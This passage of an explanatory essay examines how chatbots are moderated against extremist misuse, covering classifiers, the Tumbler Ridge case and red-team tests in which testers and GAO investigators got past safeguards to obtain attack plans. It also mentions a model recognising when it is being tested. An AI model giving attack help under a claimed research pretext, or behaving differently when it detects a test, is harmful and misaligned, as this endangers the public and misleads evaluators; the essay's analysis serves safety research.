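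This suits extremism because people disagree about what counts as extremist. Governments ban different organisations and change their lists, and a research archive may want to keep speeches that the operator of a children's game would remove. With a written policy, each operator can set its own definition, allow quotation for analysis, disallow praise and add a newly banned group on the day of the ban. The model also writes out its reasoning, so a moderator handling an appeal can see which clause it cited, though that may not be the real reason for its decision. A written policy gives people a specific text to debate, but it does not settle who should write it.

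Flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. On OpenAI's own test with multiple policies, the larger model scored 46.3 per cent and GPT-5 43.2 per cent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Both scores are too low to justify letting the model make final decisions. On two older public tests, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger model F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 per cent. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad content that gets flagged. The ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size scored 80.4 and 76.7, so the special training added only about 2.5 points.

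The report also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons through a policy, and that such reasoning can be slow and expensive. One sensible arrangement, much like Anthropic's, is therefore to have a fast classifier check everything and a reasoning model check only the doubtful cases. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already works this way for biology, starting with a quick check of the topic.

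### Checking the thoughts or only the answer

A company that runs a reasoning chatbot also has to decide whether its classifiers should check the chain of thought. They clearly should if users can read it.

There is a case for checking the chain of thought even if the service hides it from users. The chatbot writes it before the answer, so a checker could stop a harmful answer before any of it is written. The checker might also spot the excuses that Yong and Bach found, though some harmful answers come without an excuse or any other warning in the chain of thought.

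Checking the model's thoughts would also produce more false alarms. A model working out why it should refuse has to discuss the dangerous subject, and a crude checker could mistake that discussion for dangerous content. It would also mean checking more text, often far more than the answer contains.

Developers who also train the chatbot on the checker's verdicts run the risk that led OpenAI to hide the chain of thought from its judge. The safest arrangement is probably to check every answer and use the hidden thoughts as an extra warning, without training the chatbot on the result. This judgement is based on experiments with small models, though, and the published comparison by Cunningham and colleagues is between reading the answer alone and reading it beside its question.

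### A hundred harmful conversations in a million

Blocking an answer is a mild measure, since an innocent user loses only one reply if the block is a mistake. Companies also use classifiers to decide whose conversations a person should read. Because harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful (an invented figure). A classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.004 × 999,900, or about 4,000, false ones. The probability that a flagged conversation is harmful is then

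P(harmful | flagged) = 95 / (95 + 4,000) ≈ 2.3 per cent.

About 43 people come under suspicion for every one who deserves it, and five harmful conversations still go undetected. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, checking all the alarms from the million conversations takes about 340 hours, or more than three and a half hours for each real case found.

Human review helps but doesn't remove the problem. If reviewers judge nine out of ten alarms correctly, they will pass on about 86 real cases and 400 false ones. If a company reported all of these to the police, more than four in five reports would be wrong.

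Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would leave about 500 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in six would be real. Looking at behaviour over time could help even more. If the earlier figures, including the 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate, are applied to users instead of conversations, each flag multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by 0.95/0.004, or about 240. One flag raises the probability to 2.3 per cent and a second to about 85 per cent. The 85 per cent figure holds only if a user's false alarms are independent, and they often won't be. For example, a crime novelist who sets off the classifier once will probably set it off again.

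### Bans, police and Tumbler Ridge

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts. Trained staff then read the conversation in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, send it for a deeper investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police.

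In the best-known test of such a system, the automated part worked. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

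OpenAI said it had considered a referral but that the activity didn't indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also said it keeps the threshold high because unannounced police visits can cause distress and reporting people raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

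The ban achieved little, because Van Rootselaar had used a second account, as Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. In the same letter, O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referral, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She said that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police under the new criteria, and she promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026).

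Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in California that month, and their lawyers explain the company's silence differently. They allege that OpenAI didn't report Van Rootselaar "because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to AFP's *OpenAI facing 'waves' of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026). They also dispute that the ban was real, alleging that OpenAI tells banned users how to come back.

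The base-rate arithmetic shows why a company might worry about reporting thousands of people, and why most of the reports might be wrong, but it applies only to raw alarms. Once trained staff have read a conversation and found a credible threat, a report is much more likely to be right, and the number of other alarms is a poor reason to do nothing. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 further suits filed in September, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators did find a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the executive they name took part in the decision or that public relations played any role.

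British Columbia sued as well, and its complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's responses reinforced the shooter's violent ideas, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

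On 3 December 2026, the judge ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the redactions include conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The ruling is about access to the records and doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent. But the logs may show whether the trained refusal also failed. If it did, the dispute is about more than the failure to make a phone call.

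### The objection from privacy

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The law professor Michael Geist opposes a lower threshold for reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that it would encourage companies to watch users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. He also doubts that a duty to report would stop at chatbots, because technology companies handle almost everything people write, including emails and text messages.

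Experts quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* add that biased classifiers could flag minority groups more often, and that people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police visit. Reviewers won't notice troubled people who stop talking to the chatbot, so the second concern is about safety as well as privacy. Some people compare AI companies to therapists, who may have to warn a potential victim. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, replies that therapists are trained to assess threats and must meet strict legal standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and accountability.

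These are good arguments against reporting every alarm, but they are weaker against reporting the few cases that remain after careful review. OpenAI now says it would report this one. The province also points out that OpenAI already had the user's name and email address, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, though the policy did not require it to do so.

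Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for cases involving violence. One advocate thinks the bill's effect will depend on details not yet worked out, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Geist would first require companies to publish their criteria for reporting users and an annual count of the reports they make.

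Those figures would help, but they would leave out the people a company considered reporting but didn't. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged over the past year to the police. A published count from that review would show how many other users had looked as dangerous as Van Rootselaar did in June 2025, and whether "thousands" is close.

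## How often current chatbots still help with attack planning

Usually only the company that runs a chatbot can read what it told a dangerous user, so outsiders pose as dangerous users and grade the answers. Several groups did this with widely used chatbots in 2025 and 2026. Their headline results range from usable help in about a third of answers to attack plans from every chatbot in the test. Much of that range comes from differences in how the groups asked and what they counted.

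### One question, one answer

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. According to its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), testers sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, about 90 to each. Every prompt was a single question in English. The testers didn't follow up or try again after a refusal, and they covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list.

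Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor. That is fair for users who keep trying, since more attempts can only get them more help. But the results don't establish a floor for the other 125 kinds of misuse, which the models might refuse more or less often.

The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. Around a third of responses gave an attacker usable help, meaning more than a web search would easily turn up, and the remaining tenth or so neither fully refused nor gave usable help. Hedged compliance was the most common kind of non-refusal, at 15 per cent of all responses. A grader who read only the opening of each answer would have counted these hedged responses as refusals too and reported a refusal rate of 72 per cent.

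Two of the 27 models had already been altered to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. If every model got the same number of prompts, and if compliance by these two always counted as usable help, the other 25 gave usable help about 28 per cent of the time. The altered models therefore raise the overall figure but don't account for most of it.

The average also covers very different chatbots. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* gives safety scores out of 100 for the four best known: 98 for Claude, 90 for Gemini, 86 for ChatGPT and 83 for Grok. Claude fully refused 89 per cent of the time, while the rate for one leading product was below 50 per cent, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). But the comparison isn't fair, because the testers used a paid, more advanced version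 of Claude and the lightest consumer setting of the others. A paid version doesn't seem to be essential for safety, since Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked alongside Claude as one of the safest.

The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about several other kinds of weapon. One would expect this gap from models that refuse requests based on their resemblance to training examples. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because far more people have lawful reasons to ask about ordinary weapons than about bombs.

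### A terrorist and a researcher ask the same thing

The testers wrote three versions of each request, which differed only in whether the user stated a harmful, neutral or research purpose. The models complied 17 per cent of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of the time when the user claimed to be doing research.

The benchmark's second edition, published in October 2026, found the same pattern at lower levels. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2 per cent of the time, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), while users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9 per cent of the time. The second edition used far more models and a much longer list of questions than the first, so the fall from 17 to 2 per cent in three months can't show whether chatbots improved.

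Adam Hadley, founder of Tech Against Terrorism, argues that a model that refuses the terrorist but helps the researcher isn't safe and has only "been made polite". He has a point, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. But some of the difference in treatment is deliberate. OpenAI's rules take stated intent into account, so a model that followed them perfectly would still treat the two users differently.

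The 16.9 per cent figure is more worrying than the gap between it and 2 per cent, because a model trained on safe completions should withhold any answer that would make an attack materially easier, even from the researcher.

### Three in five failed and two passed

For the second edition, Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them on 627 questions. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Only two passed, both made by Anthropic, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The remaining models neither passed nor failed.

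A model fails if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scores below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently the model refuses, and dangerous subjects count for more. According to figures in The National, the 134 models divide as follows.

| Worst result | Models | Share of the 134 |
|---|---|---|
| A complete answer | 81 | 60.4% |
| Useful advice, but no complete answer | 51 | 38.1% |
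| Provisional pass | 2 | 1.5% |

The "three in five" figure refers to 81 of the 134 models. Counting useful advice as a failure too raises the number to 132, or 98.5 per cent.

Falcon3-7B scored 99 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, but neither was one of the two models that passed. Each must have given at least one answer that Tech Against Terrorism considered useful to an attacker.

Many of the models that failed did so because of very few answers. LBC reports that 41 models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information. If those 41 are all among the 81 failures, as seems likely, the other 40 each gave at most three, or less than half a per cent of the questions.

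The chance of failing also grows with the length of the test. A model that completely answers one mass-casualty question in a thousand would have a 47 per cent chance of failing if all 627 questions were about mass-casualty attacks (1 − 0.999⁶²⁷). Some were about other subjects, such as radicalising people, so the real chance would be lower.

The rule makes sense as a safety standard because even one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject may be unacceptable. But the number of models that failed shows little about how often a chatbot helps. The rates for the user who claims to be a terrorist and the user who claims to be a researcher are more useful for that.

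Of the 81 models that gave a complete answer, 24 gave one to a user who had plainly stated a wish to cause mass harm, which is hard to excuse. The benchmark also included 13 models without their guardrails. All 13 gave complete answers, and some of the 24 may be among them. Even if all 13 are part of the ranking, 68 of the remaining 121 models (56 per cent) gave a complete answer.

Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't measure whether a person could act on an answer. It also has an interest in the subject, because it produces a benchmark and wants governments and developers to pay for independent ones. It sent the companies its findings on 8 October, a day before The National ran its story, so they had little time to check the results.

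Meta told CBS News that it had run safety evaluations on Llama 3.1 and that its policy prohibits harmful uses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, welcomed the benchmark as "one signal amongst many". But he objected to the recommendations and called some of them incompatible with open research.

### Four chatbots and a government watchdog

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, gave its testers much more time. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, covers secret tests that GAO investigators ran that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial chatbots to threaten national security or the economy.

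GAO used surveys and web traffic to pick the four chatbots and randomly assigned them to two scenarios, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Two got a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two got one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards, and each chatbot supplied usable attack plans in less than 12 hours. GAO didn't disclose the prompts, the methods or which chatbot had produced which plan.

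The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. They didn't test every instruction, and they found mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one date was wrong and some maps were inaccurate. The investigators also assembled the plans themselves, using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers, so an untrained person with the same transcripts might have produced a less viable plan.

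GAO accepted that its tests covered a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support a ranking of the chatbots. But its skilled investigators succeeded with all four chatbots. If they had the same chance of success with each, and that chance were below 47 per cent, they would succeed with all four less than one time in twenty. The result is therefore good evidence that people with this much skill and time often succeeded against the chatbots of spring 2026.

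The safeguards around the models didn't do much better than the trained refusals. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Removing an answer doesn't help much if the user has already copied it. A late suspension could still matter in a real case if the company also told the police before the user acted.

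### Three bad answers out of 325

OpenAI's reply shows that a chatbot can behave well nearly all the time and still fail this kind of test. The company reviewed 325 responses. It identified three ChatGPT responses that fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. If those three were among the 325, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules in less than 1 per cent of its answers, but the investigators still got the help they sought.

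Kevin Walsh of GAO described a similar record from more than 300 prompts that he discussed with one of the companies, which he didn't name. Company staff told GAO that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. Walsh agreed that these results were almost a showcase for the safeguards, but said the safeguards hadn't worked every time.

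OpenAI and GAO may also disagree about which answers were harmful. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both claims can be true. An attacker can combine many individually harmless answers into a plan, which a policy that judges one answer at a time will tend to miss.

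OpenAI then sent the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. It reported that Astra refused the prompts that had led to the three bad responses and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. Resending old requests is also an easy test, because the investigators had written each one in reply to the older ChatGPT. If they had been talking to Astra, they would have seen its refusals and tried something else. To find out whether Astra is harder to misuse, GAO would have to spend another 12 hours testing it.

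Anthropic concedes that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. But it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, and it objected that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot. Without one, the test couldn't measure how much chatbots add to what people can do on their own. GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic also asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, which seems reasonable even if GAO keeps the methods from the public.

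Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it had since improved every layer of its technology.

### Twenty tries

The difference between a single question and 12 hours of trying is large enough to explain much of the disagreement. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

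1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a chatbot fails on 5 per cent of harmful requests, the chance that it fails at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The table gives the chance for other failure rates and includes a series of 300 attempts, about the number of prompts Walsh discussed.

| Failure rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
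| 1% | 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts to get a harmful answer aren't independent. Suppose that a chatbot always answers one harmful request in 20 and always refuses the other 19. Its average failure rate is 5 per cent, but someone who sends the same request 20 times still has only a 5 per cent chance of an answer. Most chatbots are less consistent than that. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled several answers to the same harmful request, small models often gave a mixture of safe and harmful ones.

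A person who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the formula predicts. A company that suspends the account after the fifth attempt would end the series early, which is one of the better arguments for safeguards outside the model.

Someone planning an attack may also need more than one harmful answer. If they need three separate ones, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing one, their chance of getting all three in 20 independent attempts is only about 7.5 per cent. A single harmful answer therefore matters more for a simple attack than for a complicated one.

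Tests of Llama 3.1 give some idea of how often a persistent attacker can succeed. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 97 out of 100 when Tech Against Terrorism asked it plain questions. But in Cisco's January 2025 test, a program that searched for jailbreaks succeeded on 96 per cent of prompts against a Llama 3.1 model, possibly of a different size. The same model could easily produce both results.

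Few public tests so far cover the range between a single question and a day of professional effort, where most real conversations fall. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* announces a benchmark, still in development, that simulates conversations in which a user glorifies attacks or moves towards violence.

### The same kind of failure, counted differently

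In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots. Their researchers posed as 13-year-olds and got help in about 75 per cent of responses. This is more than twice the rate in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, although chatbots should be more careful with children. But the two tests used different chatbots, questions and graders, so the difference isn't enough to conclude that children get weaker protection or that chatbots improved between March and July.

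The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that the models produced dangerous content 68 per cent of the time when given a prompt about illegal firearms. Their overall scores ranged from 57 out of 100 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

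Another of its prompts asked for two kinds of public address that together might help someone plan an attack. The models gave specific details in 44 per cent of cases. A grader looking for secret or technical knowledge would see no help in these answers, because anyone could find the addresses on a map, but one who asks whether the combination would have alarmed a sensible person would call them a failure.

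The results below look contradictory only if one reads them all as the same rate.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Responses that gave help | About 75% |
| Tech Against Terrorism, pilot | Responses that gave usable help | About 33% |
| Tech Against Terrorism, second edition | Models with at least one complete answer | 60% |
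| GAO | Chatbots that supplied a plan within 12 hours | 100% (4 of 4) |
| OpenAI's review of the GAO test | ChatGPT responses that broke OpenAI's rules | About 1% (3 of 325) |

The last two rows partly cover the same conversations. If a company reports its failures per response and an investigator reports whether the whole attempt succeeded, their figures can differ by a factor of a hundred and both be correct.

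The choice of account also matters. SpaceXAI told GAO that its moderation varies between accounts, and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. That suggests lighter moderation for paying Americans, in which case GAO's result for Grok may not apply to someone on a free account. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot might suggest instead that paying customers get safer answers, since Claude did best and was tested in a paid version.

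Companies release new models faster than anyone can publish tests of them. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that GAO's investigators used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. By the time GAO's report came out, newer models had replaced some of these. An OpenAI spokesperson made this point to ABC News, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. The same objection applies to almost any outside test, and it would be stronger if the companies could point to independent tests in which the new models did better.

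### The companies' own tests

AI companies report each major model's abilities and safety tests in a document called a system card. Readers could use these cards to check the results of outside tests, but companies' cards differ in how they cover extremism. According to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes extremism as a category of disallowed content, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a red-teaming scenario, and Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

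Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in those cards, so a good score could reflect refusals to praise terrorists, to write propaganda or to plan an attack. Which of these it reflects matters a great deal when comparing it with GAO's result. Attack planning may also fall under illicit behaviour, a much broader category that includes fraud and forged permits.

The way a company tests a chatbot affects the scores as much as the subject of the requests does, so a single safety score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would hide differences between tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, fixed sets of jailbreaks, and jailbreaks that take several turns. Only the multi-turn jailbreaks resemble what GAO did. The card also has a section on users under 18, which is the closest match for the test with pretend 13-year-olds.

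Yuan and colleagues' reviewers considered one in ten answers unsafe or borderline, well below the one in three in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. But the prompts in Yuan and colleagues' study came from ordinary ChatGPT users, while the pilot's testers chose questions because they would be useful to a terrorist.

Newer models aren't always safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the day before GAO's report. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that they had become easier to jailbreak at some point during development. Thezvi thinks the adjustment only partly fixed the problem. This weakens the argument that newer models have made GAO's results irrelevant.

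The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. A model that can tell a benchmark from a real user might refuse more often on the benchmark. Nobody has shown that this happened with requests about attacks, but a request that begins with the user declaring himself a terrorist looks much more like a test than the requests from GAO's undercover investigators did.

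### Reasoning switched on and off

None of these outside tests appears to have compared the same chatbot with and without reasoning, so the results can't show whether reasoning made any of the chatbots more or less likely to help. The pilot's ranking of the four best-known chatbots may partly reflect differences in how much they reasoned, because a light consumer setting may do less reasoning than a paid, more advanced one.

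Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B, which don't write a chain of thought before they answer, scored 97 and 99 in the second edition. This suggests that a model doesn't need to reason to refuse plainly worded requests. The small chat models in the experiments also refused nearly all such requests before anyone taught them to reason.

The closest thing to a proper comparison of models with and without reasoning is still the 2025 OpenAI jailbreak scenario in which the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off. However, one scenario is weak evidence, and those models are now old.

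A better test would be cheap, since Hadley told CBS News that his group can run its benchmark for $500. Someone could put the same 627 questions to a chatbot that lets users turn reasoning on and off, repeat each question several times in both modes, and compare how often it helps in each. They would need to add jailbreaks to learn about disguised requests as well, since the plain questions may be too easy to reveal a difference between the modes.

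### What governments check before release

Western governments are pressing AI companies to submit their most advanced models for security review before release. According to Tech Against Terrorism, those reviews focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and terrorism is a secondary concern. OpenAI's categories for severe risk are similar. The card for GPT-6.2 assesses biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and the model's ability to improve AI systems.

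Those priorities make sense because an engineered disease could kill far more people than a bomb. But a terrorist with a gun or a vehicle needs no help in any of those fields, and a model could pass every such review while still helping him choose a time and place. GAO's two scenarios, a conventional bombing and an attack on the grid, also fall largely outside those fields.

Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI safety. She is also considering whether to require more rigorous testing of AI models, according to FedScoop.

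## Whether chatbot answers give attackers anything new

GAO's investigators got usable attack plans from four chatbots, but they had no comparison group working without a chatbot, as Anthropic objected. If they could have done just as well with a search engine, the chatbots' answers would have given a real attacker little extra help. Terrorism specialists disagree about how much of this extra help, known as uplift, chatbots provide.

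### What terrorists could already do

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), security researchers at Coventry University, set out the sceptics' case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* They accept that terrorists use chatbots and will use them more, but they think chatbots mostly help terrorists do familiar things faster.

One argument is based on the idea of an affordance, which is what a tool allows a particular user to do, whether or not its designer intended it. For example, the Provisional IRA turned a cheap gadget for motorists into a bomb part in the 1970s. A tool has a false affordance when it seems to offer something it doesn't deliver, such as when a chatbot gives a confident but wrong answer about a weapon.

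Glazzard and colleagues combine two existing lists of criteria to work out which tools appeal to terrorists. They sort the 19 criteria into capability, availability and effect, and admit that nobody has properly tested either list. Chatbots do well on availability because they are cheap and easy to use, though only 13 per cent of people in Chad were online in 2025. The researchers see less benefit to a terrorist's capability. Someone planning to attack a well-guarded site would learn more from a chatbot, and faster, than from the site's own web pages. However, the chatbot draws on information that was already available, and terrorists have scouted targets from their laptops for years.

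Researchers are most doubtful that chatbots help attackers develop new kinds of weapon. They found many imagined scenarios but little evidence that anyone had used a chatbot's answer to develop a previously unknown method of attack. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has yet to demonstrate a serious ability to use such weapons. The main difficulty was making and using them, which takes skill as well as information.

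Terrorists have historically been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, but for attacks they tend to choose whatever is cheap and easy to get. They were using knives and vehicles while governments worried about weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. Newer consumer products can fit the same pattern. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how the Islamic State adopts technology, note that the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses.

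Glazzard and colleagues also warn that exaggerating the danger diverts money and attention from other threats, and that public alarm can lead governments into bad decisions. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified partly by the fear that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction. Some officials still use similarly alarming language. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared terrorist groups' plans for AI to "digital nuclear weapons", according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*.

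The weak point in the sceptics' case is that few researchers had studied the question. Glazzard and colleagues cite a systematic review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed what terrorists gain from easier access to information, and only in passing. With so little research, a lack of evidence for uplift is only weak evidence that there isn't any. Glazzard and colleagues also cite an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who thought that jihadists weren't using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Within months, a Cambridge researcher published interviews with former jihadists who said that they had used it a lot.

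### How small gains add up

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with much of the sceptics' reasoning about which tools terrorists prefer, but disagrees that the risk is overstated. In his view, people who say the information was already online assume that a single secret turns a harmless person into a bomber. A chatbot can help without revealing any secrets, by gathering scattered facts, correcting mistakes, answering follow-up questions and treating the project as serious when nobody else would. An old manual can't do most of this. Hadley thinks these small nudges add up over a long conversation, especially for someone who is radicalising alone.

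If a chatbot modestly improves the odds at each step of a plan, it can more than double the plan's chance of success. Suppose that a plan has five steps, that each has a 60 per cent chance of going right, and that the plan fails if any step fails. The chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If a chatbot raises the chance for every step to 70 per cent, the plan's chance of success rises to about 17 per cent.

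But the chatbot may not be able to help with every step. Getting materials, keeping the plan secret and going through with it aren't mainly problems of information. If the chatbot improves only two of the five steps, the chance of success rises from 8 to about 11 per cent. And if it makes a mistake the user doesn't notice, the chance may fall.

Encouragement is even harder to measure. Jaswant Singh Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and he was later convicted of treason. Glazzard and colleagues note that he had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend". Comparing a chatbot's answers with search engine results would miss any effect those conversations had, because search engines don't provide companionship.

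Using a chatbot can also expose an attacker because, unlike reading a book, it leaves a record that may warn the company beforehand or serve as evidence afterwards. This offsets some of the help the chatbot gives, but only if someone reads the record in time and acts on it. At Tumbler Ridge, the company read the record but didn't tell the police.

Hadley and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to. Both could probably accept the prediction in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They would still disagree about how much the small gains add up to, which would have to be measured.

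### Chatbot answers against web searches

In the pilot of its benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much chatbot answers add to what is already public. Its testers had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to a prompt and collected what a competent person could have found in public sources in a comparable time. They then graded how far the chatbot's answer went beyond that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also considered accuracy, since a confident but false answer does not help an attacker.

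On these topics and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches had found. Two of the 27 had no guardrails, so at least 13 of the other 25 did so. Nine models gave answers that the graders considered accurate and detailed enough to act on.

"At least once" is a low standard. A model that beats a search on only 2 per cent of weapons questions has a 45 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 30 questions (1 − 0.98³⁰). So the 15 models may have beaten the searches often or hardly ever.

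On weapons topics, 12 models never provided more than the searches did, although about a third of all answers in the pilot counted as usable help. The models may have refused the most obviously dangerous questions and helped more with planning and other subjects. The graders may also have been stricter about weapons because they checked accuracy. In either case, the one-third figure doesn't mean that a third of the answers contained new information about weapons.

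The result also depends heavily on the searches used for comparison. LBC describes the standard as a quick Google search, which is easier to beat than what a competent person could find. A plotter may also have weeks to prepare. If a chatbot produces in two minutes what would otherwise take two evenings of reading, the time saved may matter a great deal to an impatient teenager but very little to an organised group.

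Tech Against Terrorism designed the benchmark, ran it and graded the answers itself. There is no reason to think it graded dishonestly, but deciding whether an answer "meaningfully" exceeds a page of search results takes judgement, and people who spend their careers countering terrorism may be quick to see danger. Grades from an independent panel that didn't know which text came from a chatbot would be more convincing.

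A trial with human participants would be better still. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group only a search engine and the other a search engine and a chatbot, and set both a harmless task that needs similar skills. Then

uplift = P(success with the chatbot) − P(success without it).

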